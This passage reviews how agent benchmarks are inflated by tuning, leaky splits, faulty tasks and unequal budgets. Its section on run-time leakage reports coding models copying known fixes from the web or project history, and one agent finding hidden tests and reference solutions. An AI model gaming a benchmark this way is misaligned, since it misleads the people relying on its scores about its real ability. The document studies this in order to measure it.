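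Tang and colleagues report an improvement of 18.79 points for GPT-4.1, from 55.15% to 73.94%. But 13.33 of those points come from giving the ordinary agent three attempts and counting the best. The remaining 5.46 points are the gain over the same agent with three attempts.

Tang and colleagues' argument about comparability is better. A new agent needs to be compared with earlier results on the same questions, and many such results exist for the public set. However, if every team develops on these questions, a comparison partly measures how thoroughly each team has tuned to them. They also used the public questions to compare retrieval methods, store sizes and versions with one component missing. Some of the differences were tiny. Removing one component lowered the score from 61.21% to 60.00%, a difference of two questions.

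We can use their error analysis to test the gain in the first row. Agent KB corrected 25 of GPT-4.1's errors and introduced 15 new ones (exact p = 0.15). With Claude 3.7, it corrected 22 and introduced 11 (p = 0.08). Improvement with both models is encouraging, but neither result is statistically significant on its own, even before allowing for any tuning on the same questions.

One way to meet both needs is to publish both scores, as *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) did. Its agent scored 67.1% on GAIA's hidden test set and 75.2% in the paper's main comparison, which apparently used the 165 public questions, since the paper's scores match whole numbers out of 165. We would expect a drop like this 8-point one from tuning, but it doesn't prove that tuning was the cause, because the hidden questions may be harder and the difference is only about 1.9 standard errors.

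Another option is to divide the public questions. *VeRO* uses 50 GAIA questions to improve its agents and another 87 to measure them. This keeps the measurement separate from the tuning but makes it less precise. If two agents disagree on 20% of the 87 questions, only a difference of about 13 points or more is reliably detectable.

### Research agents tested on other benchmarks

The strongest check on tuning is to select an agent on one set of tasks and then measure it on benchmarks that other people built. Weco AI did this with an agent that rewrites its own code, which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

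The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling problem, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system runs the rewritten agent on the same tasks with the same spending limit and grades its solutions on private data. If the grade beats the best so far, the rewritten agent becomes the new starting point.

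In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The private data was useful because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score but not on the private one.

Still, the private data acted as a validation set, because the system kept whichever agent did best on it. With 99 proposals, some of the rise in score is probably luck. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the best of 100 equally good agents would score about 0.025 too high. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a lucky rewrite does lasting harm, since all later rewrites start from it.

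Some of the rise may also come from a patch in the final agent that helps on only one selection task. The scoring program for that task counted every test case as failed if any one crashed. The patch prevents this, which may raise the grade without making the agent better at research.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested four agents on benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. They compared the original agent, the agents after five and seven accepted rewrites, and a product that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. The table gives each score with its standard error.

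| Benchmark | Original | After five rewrites | After seven rewrites | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

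Much of the improvement carried over. Both rewritten agents beat the original on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which had no counterpart among the selection tasks. This is good evidence that the process found real improvements, although the weather result rests on one task with three runs per agent, and the original agent's runs varied enormously.

The evidence that the last two accepted rewrites helped is weaker. They raised the grade on the selection tasks, but outside those tasks they clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. They made almost no difference on FML-Bench, and on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 the agent after five rewrites scored slightly higher than the final one. A team that looked only at the selection grade would have overestimated the gain from these rewrites.

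The final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is also narrower than the paper suggests with its summary that it "matches or exceeds" that agent everywhere. The final agent is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the difference is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and much less than that on FML-Bench.

Gains can also depend on the model. AIDE² selected its agents with Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues also ran the original and final agents with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The final agent stayed ahead on ALE-Bench with both models, but its gain on MLE-Bench with Fable 5 was within one standard error.

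Only one of the three complete runs of AIDE² was tested for transfer. The other two accepted two and four rewrites, so a typical run may produce a smaller improvement than the tested run.

### Keeping related tasks together

Splitting tasks at random doesn't guarantee a clean test, because two tasks can be worded differently but have the same answer. If they land in different sets, an agent with a memory can carry the answer from one set to the other. Group-aware splitting prevents this by putting all related tasks in the same set.

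Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own experiment, reported in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* Their agent translates database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL and keeps a memory of lessons from past translations. They scored each translation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference example from the PostgreSQL documentation. On 367 test tasks, adding the memory raised the average score by 0.015, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.025. The score also rose as the agent gained experience, as it would if the agent were learning.

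The researchers had checked that no Oracle example appeared in both the training and test sets, but not whether any PostgreSQL reference did. Several Oracle examples often shared the same reference, and 264 of the 367 test tasks (72%) had one that also appeared in training. On the other 103 tasks, the gain from memory was 0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.011.

A program with no language model scored 0.222 by finding the most similar Oracle example in the training set and copying its reference. The best version of the agent scored 0.163. On the 103 tasks without shared references, the copying program scored only 0.109, lower than every version of the agent.

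Grynets and colleagues then re-split the tasks, keeping those with the same reference together, and reran the agent. The average gain across groups was 0.005, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.017. This doesn't rule out a small benefit from memory, but it isn't good evidence of one. When they averaged over individual tasks instead of groups, 88% of the gain came from a single reference shared by 42 test tasks.

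The same thing happens when researchers treat repeated runs of a task as separate data. *GRADE* (2026) tests a method for predicting whether an agent's run will succeed. On 600 runs of SWE-agent, the method improved predictions by 0.085 with a random split, but made them worse by 0.011 when all runs of a task stayed on the same side of the split. The 600 runs covered only 35 tasks, so a predictor could do well on the random split by recognizing the task. Both results are weak evidence, because the agent solved only five of the 35 tasks even once.

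Examples can also be related in less obvious ways. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, trained a model to compare two possible tool calls in the same situation. They never put a comparison of A with B in the training set and the reverse comparison, B with A, in the validation set.

Researchers need a rule for deciding which tasks are related. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a large collection of tasks in ordinary software, scores pairs of tasks for similarity and links those that are very similar or nearly identical. It then groups tasks that are linked directly or through other tasks, and puts each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This leaves 9,720 tasks for training and 2,500 for testing. The rule restricts the split very little because about 94% of the groups contain a single task.

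A broader grouping rule can make a split impossible. When Grynets and colleagues tried to group tasks by both reference and section of the documentation, 96% of the tasks ended up in one group. They settled for grouping by reference alone, which leaves tasks on similar topics on both sides of the split. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) faces a similar problem because one software repository supplies almost half its tasks. It divides that repository between the training and test sets and keeps each of the others entirely in one set. Of the 109 held-out code-generation tasks, 47 come from the repository that the model trained on and 62 from unfamiliar ones. Scoring the two groups separately can show whether the agent's ability to write this kind of code extends beyond the project it trained on.

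When there are few groups, splitting by group can also leave some kinds of question out of the test set. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, every question that could refer to two different business measures went into the development and validation sets. The agent's main method for handling ambiguity deals with those questions, so the test set did not cover it.

### Answers that an agent finds during the test

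An agent can score too high even if its developers have never looked at the test tasks, because it may find the answers while it works. This is leakage at run time, and it differs from tuning, which puts information about the test into the agent beforehand. Any agent with web access could look up the answers to GAIA's public questions. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) raises this risk for its own GAIA results, uses a script to check the trajectories for leakage, and does not claim a place on the leaderboard.

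The problem is already large on coding benchmarks. Their tasks usually come from bugs that a project fixed long ago, so the fix is often on the web. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* explains that an auditing agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting, without being told which had passed. The agent judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

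In 57% of all attempts, the model found the fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the copy of the project's history that came with the task and found the later change that fixed the bug. One agent found a web page with the benchmark's hidden tests and reference solutions.

Cursor then reran the models with both routes closed. It removed the project's history before each attempt and blocked the internet except for approved sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

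These figures also show that a model may retrieve a fix it could have written itself. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the 87 points, but closing the routes lowered the score by only 14. If all the losses came from tasks with retrieved fixes, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

Models differ in how often they look up answers, so leakage can change their ranking. The next table shows four results from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

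| Model and setting | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

With open access, Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points. With restricted access, it trails by more than 4.

The drop in score is only an approximate measure of leakage. Blocking the internet also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading documentation, and it doesn't stop a model from using fixes it remembers from training. Jain notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that models looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later project history, so someone who runs the benchmark with newer copies may see a smaller effect.

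Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A programmer at work would be right to use an existing fix. But most new bugs have no published fix, so a score earned by looking up fixes will overstate how well the agent handles new bugs.

### Faulty tasks and the limits of a private split

Some errors in a score come from the tasks themselves. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

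Some tests accept only one way of writing the solution, although the task description doesn't specify it. Some descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and a few point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

Faulty tests and leakage can make each other worse. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, so it failed only about 94 of the 731 tasks and must have passed at least 106 of the 200 that the pipeline flagged as broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the pipeline found them in only about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark). If a test requires the original wording, a copy of the original fix will pass, while a correct solution written from scratch may fail. Overly strict tests therefore probably favour agents that look up the answer.

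A private split, whose tasks and answers the benchmark's owner keeps secret, prevents developers from reading the test tasks and tuning to them. It also keeps the answers out of search results and training data, unless they're public in some other form. Hiding the task list doesn't help much if the tasks come from open-source projects, because the fixes are still on the web. Jain therefore prefers tasks from non-public code, which let agents use the internet normally during the test.

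Keeping a test hidden doesn't prevent selection bias. A team that submits ten equally good variants and publishes the highest score gains the same 2.3 points as before, without seeing any of the questions. To prevent this, the test's owner has to limit submissions or publish all of them.

Keeping test tasks secret also does not make them more varied. STeP's fixed addresses would still have raised its score on secret WebArena tasks that used the same websites. Only tasks on unfamiliar websites would have revealed that it relied on those addresses.

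Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it had the task descriptions, the tests, the reference solutions and many models' attempts. The owner of a private benchmark has to audit the tasks in this way itself or show them to reviewers it trusts. Otherwise, the benchmark could have as many broken tasks as SWE-bench Pro without anyone outside knowing.

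## What tool-call, step and stage limits make equal

Even on private, well-checked tasks, one agent can beat another because it had the resources to do more work. Researchers try to rule this out by giving both agents the same budget of tool calls, steps or money. But agents with equal budgets in one of these units can have very different budgets in another.

### Seven units and how to count them

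| Limit on | What counts | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Each search, page fetch or shell command | How long the model reasons, how much text a tool returns |
| Steps | Each cycle of one model output and its results | Tool calls and tokens in a step |
| Stages | Each phase of a workflow | Almost everything inside a phase |
| Model requests | Each call to a model, including calls by planners and checkers | Tokens per request |
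| Tokens | All text the model reads and writes, or only what it writes | Price per token, tool use |
| Money | Tokens and tool calls multiplied by their prices | How the agent divides its spending |
| Time | Minutes on the clock, or minutes minus waiting | Work done per minute, which depends on the machines |

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) open-source program for running evaluations, can enforce several of these limits. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines a "turn" as one response from the model. In a plain loop, a turn is the same as a step and as a model request, but the three counts differ when a scaffold calls the model for other purposes. For example, Inspect does not count requests that shorten a long conversation as turns, although they use tokens and cost money.

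Token counts grow faster than step counts because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens over 20 steps and 820,000 over 40. Inspect can count all tokens, only those the model writes, or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. If the limit is set in money, the cost of a long attempt depends heavily on how much of its input the provider has stored from earlier requests. In AISI's example prices, stored input costs a tenth of the normal rate for one model and a twentieth for another.

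Inspect offers two time limits. One counts all elapsed time, and the other counts only working time, which excludes time the agent spends waiting, such as when a provider's server is busy. AISI advises setting both, because the working-time limit can miss work that continues in the background.

### Budget and realised cost

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, define a budget for tool calls formally. An agent has K tools and a budget b = (b₁, …, b_K), where bᵢ is the largest number of calls it may make to tool i on one question. If cᵢ(x) is the number of calls it actually makes on question x, it must satisfy

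cᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every tool i and every question x

Under this definition, an agent limited to 100 searches and 100 page fetches can't make 150 searches, even if it never opens a page. A single limit of 200 calls would allow the 150 searches.

The budget is only a ceiling. What the agent consumes is its realised cost, which Liu and colleagues express in money:

C(x) = token cost + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) × Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the price of one call to tool i. They set it at 0.1 cents for both searches and page fetches.

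A limit on tool calls can leave most of an agent's cost unrestricted. Liu and colleagues ran the ReAct loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, with a limit of 100 calls for each tool. The agent averaged 14.24 searches and 1.36 page fetches per question and never reached the limit. Its average cost was 9.9 cents per question. Tool calls accounted for about 1.6 cents of this, and the rest, around 84%, went on tokens, which the budget didn't restrict.

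Liu and colleagues limited tool calls because these determine how much outside information an agent can gather, and because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. Both are good reasons to limit tool calls in web search, but the limit doesn't make token use equal.

### Parallel searches, helpers and retries

If an agent sends five searches at once, a step limit counts them as one step and a tool-call limit counts them as five calls. With a limit of ten steps, this agent can make 50 searches, while an agent that sends one search per step can make ten. Models differ in how many calls they send at once. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use in products, Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.80 tool calls per turn and some other models made at least four. At those rates, Seed-2.1-Pro would make 45 calls over 25 turns and the other models would make at least 100.

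Counting calls corrects this. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives an agent one budget for a whole set of problems and counts each executed action against it, instead of each turn. But five searches in a row are usually more useful than five at once, because the agent can use each result to choose the next search. An equal call limit can therefore still favor an agent that searches in sequence.

A single tool call can also contain many actions. One Python call can open 50 files in a loop, while one command to print a file usually opens one. In the framework measurements in *AgentLens*, Python accounted for 55% of tool calls in smolagents, while SWE-agent relied mostly on shell commands that search or print files. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on web agents that store sequences of actions as reusable skills, counts every action inside a skill against the budget.

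Sometimes the tool is itself an agent. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a coordinating agent sends requests to a search agent and an execution agent, with a limit of eight "orchestrator-paid" tool calls per GAIA question. If each call led a search agent to make six searches, the eight calls would cover 48 searches. A fair comparison with a single agent would count all 48, plus the search agent's model requests.

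The same problem can occur in Inspect, because a helper agent's limits start over each time another agent calls it as a tool. A helper with a limit of 50,000 tokens can use 500,000 over ten calls, unless a limit on the whole attempt stops it earlier.

Per-agent limits also favour larger teams. If each agent is allowed 20 tool calls, a team of three can make 60, while a single agent can make only 20. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) avoids this by capping a team's total model calls.

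A limit of "at most four stages" is especially hard to apply because it leaves "stage" undefined. A pipeline that plans, searches, writes and checks has four stages. An agent that works in a single loop could count as having one stage, which favours the agent because it can continue for hundreds of steps. But if each cycle of the loop counts as a stage, the agent must answer after four cycles, which favours the pipeline.

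*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a better rule for workflows that can move back and forth between subtasks. It limits tool calls within each segment and also keeps a running total across segments. Tool calls in a single loop can be totaled the same way, so the total can serve as a common limit.

A limit also needs a rule for counting failed calls. *The Default Trap* (2026), which studies planning in tool-using agents, counts every attempted call, including errors and repeats. Inspect counts a model request once, after any retries. These rules suit different failures. A badly formed search is the model's mistake and part of its performance, so it should count toward the limit, but a retry caused by the provider's overloaded server should not.

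Whether submitting an answer counts as an action can matter as much as whether retries do. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a benchmark of exploration in a simulated world, an agent has 200 actions, and submitting its conclusion uses one of them. It also has up to 100 extra turns to repair replies in the wrong format. *R³-Bench* lets an agent submit its answers after the budget has run out. If submitting uses an action and the agent doesn't know this, it may use its last action on a search and never answer.

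### Equal stages and a fivefold difference in tool calls

A stage limit controls little, as this invented example shows. Agents A and B both plan, gather evidence, write an answer and check it, under a limit of four stages. A makes 6 tool calls while gathering evidence and 2 while checking, while B makes 30 and 10. Each call takes one step and returns 2,000 tokens, and at every step the model rereads all earlier results from the same stage.

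With k calls in a stage, the model reads 2,000 × k(k + 1)/2 tokens of tool results, including the final reading before it moves on.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stages allowed and used | 4 | 4 |
| Tool calls, gathering evidence | 6 | 30 |
| Tool calls, checking | 2 | 10 |
| Total tool calls | 8 | 40 |
| Tokens of tool results read | 48,000 | 1,040,000 |

The stage limits are equal, but B makes five times as many tool calls and reads almost 22 times as many tokens. If B scores five points higher, its design may be better, or A might have done as well with 32 more calls.

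A common limit of 40 tool calls wouldn't change anything, because A would still stop at 8. A limit of 8 would cut B off while it was still gathering evidence, even if B could have answered well by planning a shorter search from the start.

### Four conditions for a fair comparison

The case for equal limits rests on four premises:

1. The limit binds, so it actually controls how much each system uses.
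2. The unit means the same thing in both systems.
3. The developers tuned both systems for this limit.
4. All other resources are equal, or don't affect the score.

If all four are true, and chance and the choice of tasks don't explain the difference in scores, the design probably does.

The results on BrowseComp suggest that a tool-call limit may not restrict every system it applies to. Liu and colleagues compared ReAct with their own system, BATS, which plans its searches around the remaining budget and checks its answers. Both could make up to 100 calls to each tool. ReAct stopped after about 14 searches on average, while BATS used its remaining budget to start new attempts. BATS scored 24.6% and ReAct 12.6%. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it scored 18.7%, so about half of its 12-point lead came from continuing after that answer.

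ReAct was free to search more, so a user who has already paid for 100 searches can fairly count it as a weakness that ReAct stopped with most of its budget unused. But that comparison doesn't show whether BATS would win if both systems did equal work. Liu and colleagues therefore also let ReAct start fresh attempts until it had used up its budget, then took the most common answer. BATS still did better on a sample of 200 questions, which is much stronger evidence for its design than the comparison with a single ReAct attempt.

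A limit can also constrain mainly one system. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, a limit of 20 steps stopped Claude Opus 5 in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%. This difference seems to reflect a real weakness in Gemini more than an artificial effect of the limit. The human reference solutions took about 10 steps on average and never more than 18, while Gemini wasted steps by rereading files and repeating commands. Gemini still reached the limit in 44.1% of rounds when it was allowed 40 steps.

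An equal limit on tool calls doesn't treat two agents equally when one agent's call contains several of the other's. The best remedy is to count the smallest action that both systems share, as *SCAFFOLD* does. This works well if every agent acts through the same web browser, but it is much harder if one agent writes Python scripts and another has a search box. In that case, money is probably the better common unit, although prices change and developers have to publish the prices they used.

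Tuning can have a large effect when the limit is tight. Liu and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent with Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls per task. The standard version solved 36.8%. A second version, given brief advice on budgeting and a running count of used and remaining calls, solved 55.4%. The two versions averaged 46.0 and 45.7 calls and used almost the same number of tokens, so the 18.6-point gain didn't come from extra resources.

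The same addition raised ReAct's score with Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 2 points on BrowseComp, where the agent never reached the limit. The tasks and models also differ, but it makes sense that an agent would benefit most from knowing its budget when the budget is likely to run out.

An agent can't plan for a limit it doesn't know about, so we shouldn't expect it to cope with whatever limit it gets. Its developers could have told it the limit in a few lines of text. Anyone comparing two agents under a tight limit should therefore tell both how much of it remains and give both teams the same chance to tune on development tasks. Even then, a design that needs a long search may do badly at 50 calls and well at 200, which is a reason to test more than one limit.

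The premise about other resources is the hardest to satisfy, even when the limit constrains every system. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent had 24 turns per task, and 70% to 90% of runs on the hardest tasks reached that limit. The agent used nearly the same number of turns whether it had its full conversation or only a fraction of it, but its tool calls differed. With the full conversation, it never used more than twice the reference number of tool calls. With only a fraction, it exceeded that number in all ten runs in each of two settings, apparently because it had to look up lost information again.

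The amount a model reasons can also matter. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave every coding agent at most 100 main model requests, but they note that "equal request limits do not imply equal-dollar budgets." Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from low to high increased the average cost of a repair attempt from $0.26 to $0.92, and the share of successful repairs rose from 59.0% to 67.1%.

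Some researchers accept this inequality openly. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) compares agents that take equal numbers of steps in a simulated environment. Its planner explores several possible futures before each step, which takes many more model calls, so the paper reports calls, tokens and delay next to the scores. Comparing at equal steps is reasonable if steps in the environment are the scarce resource, as they would be for an agent operating expensive laboratory equipment. The comparison supports the claim that the planner uses each step better, but not that it uses money better.

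*ULTRADISCOVERY* has the same issue. An agent that reviews its own work gets an extra model call every ten counted actions, or about 20 over a full episode, and these calls don't count toward the limit. *SCAFFOLD* shows how to disclose such calls. On the tasks it solved, the agent averaged 5.3 calls to its main model, 7.1 to a cheaper one that finds items on the page, and 4.6 to a judge. Counting only main-model calls would miss more than two thirds of the total. The figures leave out failed tasks, which a comparison of total usage should include.

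### Published protocols

Most published protocols combine several limits. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions about the records of an invented company. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) measures how well agents use tools under tight budgets. The table compares their rules with those of three protocols already described.

| Protocol | Main limits | After a limit |
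|---|---|---|
| Gruenbaum and colleagues | 25 turns, 40 tool calls, 8,000 characters per tool response | No answer, which counts as a failure |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 main requests, 8,192 output tokens per request, 2 or 4 hours | The attempt stays in the total, and a finished repair can pass |
| Li and colleagues | 8 coordinator steps, 8 paid tool calls, a soft ceiling of 25,000 tokens | A failure if there is no usable answer |
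| *ToolBottleneckBench* | The fewest calls the task needs plus 2, and 2 more turns than calls | The attempt ends |
| *R³-Bench* | One total of tool actions for a set of problems | No more actions, but the agent can submit |

Gruenbaum and colleagues limit both turns and tool calls, so which limit stops an agent depends on how many calls it makes per turn. An agent that makes one call per turn runs out of turns after 25 calls, while one that makes four per turn runs out of calls after ten turns. Together, the limits prevent both kinds of agent from working indefinitely, but they don't give them equal numbers of turns or calls.

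Shi and colleagues count requests to the model, not shell commands, toward the limit, and let each coding product keep its own tools and way of managing context. This suits a comparison of complete scaffolds on one model, but it can't isolate the effect of one feature, because an agent whose tools do more work per request gets more done within the limit.

*ToolBottleneckBench* sets a different budget for each task. If a task needs at least six calls, for example, the agent can make eight calls over ten turns. This tests efficiency well but leaves little room for exploration. The benchmark also cuts off any response at 1,024 tokens and ends the attempt. *ToolBottleneckBench* reports that 99% of responses in successful attempts had no more than 476 tokens. This is weaker evidence for the limit than it sounds, because an attempt that needed a response over 1,024 tokens couldn't have succeeded.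 The limit is also tighter for models whose reasoning counts towards it. To check this, the researchers raised the limit up to sixteenfold in a separate test.

An agent may exceed a soft limit. Li and colleagues describe one attempt that used 27,293 tokens despite a 25,000-token ceiling, so their actual token counts are more informative than the ceiling.

### Controlled and native settings

In a controlled setting, researchers give every system the same model, tools and limits. In a native setting, each system runs as its developers intended, with its usual model and budget. Native results are closer to what a buyer will get, but they are weaker evidence about a design idea than controlled results.

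*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that learn lessons from past tasks, sets out rules for separating controlled comparisons from native results. In controlled comparisons, every method must have the same base model, tools, memory size, number of training episodes and maximum number of attempts to update its memory. Methods that need a much larger search budget, extra training data or changes to the model go in a separate table of native results. Some methods that search for new workflows can appear in both, with a restricted budget in the controlled comparison and their usual budget in the native table.

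The rules cover work done both before and during the test, whereas limits on tool calls and steps often miss the earlier work. An agent may take only ten steps per test task because its developers have already used thousands of model calls to find a good workflow. That earlier work may be worthwhile if users run the agent many times, but a comparison should report it.

Their main results table is less strict than these rules, because it lists methods that use GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 together. Readers can still compare rows with the same model. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the new method scored 78.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and the best rival method with that model scored 68.2%. This 10.6-point lead is better evidence about the design than the 39.3-point lead over ReAct with GPT-4o, which also includes a change of model.

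A separate native table also avoids forcing a system into a budget that makes no sense for it. A method that needs 100 trial workflows before it starts may look useless with a budget of five. Its native score shows what it can achieve, provided that readers also see its actual cost.

### What happens when the budget runs out

When an agent reaches the limit before finishing, researchers can count the attempt as a failure, grade whatever the agent has produced, ask for a final answer without further tool calls, or exclude the attempt. Which agent scores higher can depend on this choice.

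Gruenbaum and colleagues had nine models answer 33 questions three times each. Of the 891 attempts, 106 ended before the model answered, and the number varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly in 67 of its 99 attempts and gave no valid answer in 21. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in 69 and gave a valid answer every time.

| Treatment of attempts without a valid answer | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
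|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| Leave out | 85.9% | 69.7% |
| Assume all would have been correct | 88.9% | 69.7% |

Sol leads by 2 points under the published rule, a difference too small to be reliable on 33 questions. Leaving out the missing answers would put Opus 5 ahead by 16 points, but it would unfairly favor the agent that runs out of budget more often. Agents are more likely to run out on hard questions, so that agent would be scored on an easier set.

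Attempts that reach the limit should therefore stay in the total. Shi and colleagues keep them there, and also accept a correct repair from a coding agent that ran out of requests, because its changed code can still be tested. A question-answering agent usually produces nothing to grade until it writes its answer. AISI similarly notes that Inspect grades attempts that reach a limit but nearly always marks them incorrect.

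For questions, a better rule is to reserve one last model request in which the agent must answer without tools. Liu and colleagues use a version of this rule in their study of early stopping, where an agent that runs out of a tool budget during its first attempt answers from what it has found so far. This separates agents that had enough information but hadn't finished from agents that didn't yet have enough. The last request should have its own token allowance, and both agents should be told about the request in advance.

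Researchers should also record why each attempt ended, because readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the agent reasoned badly or reached a limit. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks that involve text and images, reports the share of failures due to its tool-call limit separately from the success rate. That share fell sharply when the limit rose from 5 calls to 10, but only slightly from 10 to 15, which suggests most of the remaining failures had other causes.

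A time limit on an entire benchmark can leave a system without a score. In the comparison of 22 frameworks by Rasheed and colleagues, a framework called Camel has no score on two of the three benchmarks, only the note "Work stopped due to time limits". On the third, it took 14.58 seconds per task, compared with 3.42 for another framework, Agent-zero. A time limit per task would have given Camel a score on all three benchmarks and shown how much its slowness lowered those scores.

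Software errors need to be recorded separately from exhausted budgets. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that, by default, Inspect grades an attempt that reaches a limit but not one that crashes. If a scaffold reports reaching its own step limit as an error, its attempts that run out of steps could be left out of the total, while a rival's count as failures.

The version of the evaluation software can matter too. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), when one agent running through Inspect's connection to a sandbox reached its limit, the whole attempt used to end. Since the release of October 31, 2026, only that agent stops, so a coordinator can continue and still answer. Two teams could therefore test the same multi-agent system with the same numerical limits and get different scores because one used a version from before this change.

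## How rankings change with the size of the budget

Two agents with the same budget can swap ranks when that budget is raised or lowered. A comparison at one budget measures the difference between their scores only at that budget. At other budgets, the difference may be larger, smaller or reversed.

### Step limits from 10 to 150

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can use the 3D graphics program Blender to reproduce a scene from images. The five tasks include arranging furniture, working out where a camera stood and animating moving objects. In the main ranking, eleven model configurations each get 30 to 80 steps, depending on the task. In a further analysis, the researchers gave all tasks the same limit and varied it from 10 to 150 steps.

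Between those two limits, overall scores (out of 100) rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and the order of the configurations changed. The difference between the largest and smallest gains, 15.7 points, is greater than the 11.6 points that separate first place from last in the main ranking.

The change in score also varied greatly by task. Scores on the camera task rose by 51.3 points on average, with gains of 15.7 to 79.2 points for individual configurations. On a task about making the parts of an object open and close, the change was between −3.0 and +6.1 points. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks would therefore have a different curve.

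Some of the changes in order are probably due to chance, because each configuration attempted each case only once. The top three in the main ranking are within 1.5 points of each other, and when Zhao and colleagues resampled the cases, the leader came first in only 64% of the resamples.

The researchers saved the state of the work at several points in an attempt and scored those states afterwards, rather than running the agents separately at each limit. This takes much less compute, since one long attempt supplies the whole curve, but an agent with a shorter limit might have behaved differently.

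If an agent doesn't know its step limit, its first ten steps are the same whether it will have to stop at 10 or at 150. Scoring a longer run after ten steps therefore gives the score the agent would get with a ten-step limit, apart from random variation. The published prompts for the camera and furniture tasks tell the agent to stop when it is satisfied with the match, and don't mention a step limit.

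An agent that knows it has only ten steps could work differently from one that is cut off after ten without warning. On the camera task, it could settle for a rough position early instead of refining its guess until the views match. The retrospective curve therefore probably underestimates what agents could do if they knew they had few steps. The agents that do best when cut off also aren't necessarily the ones that would adapt best to a known limit.

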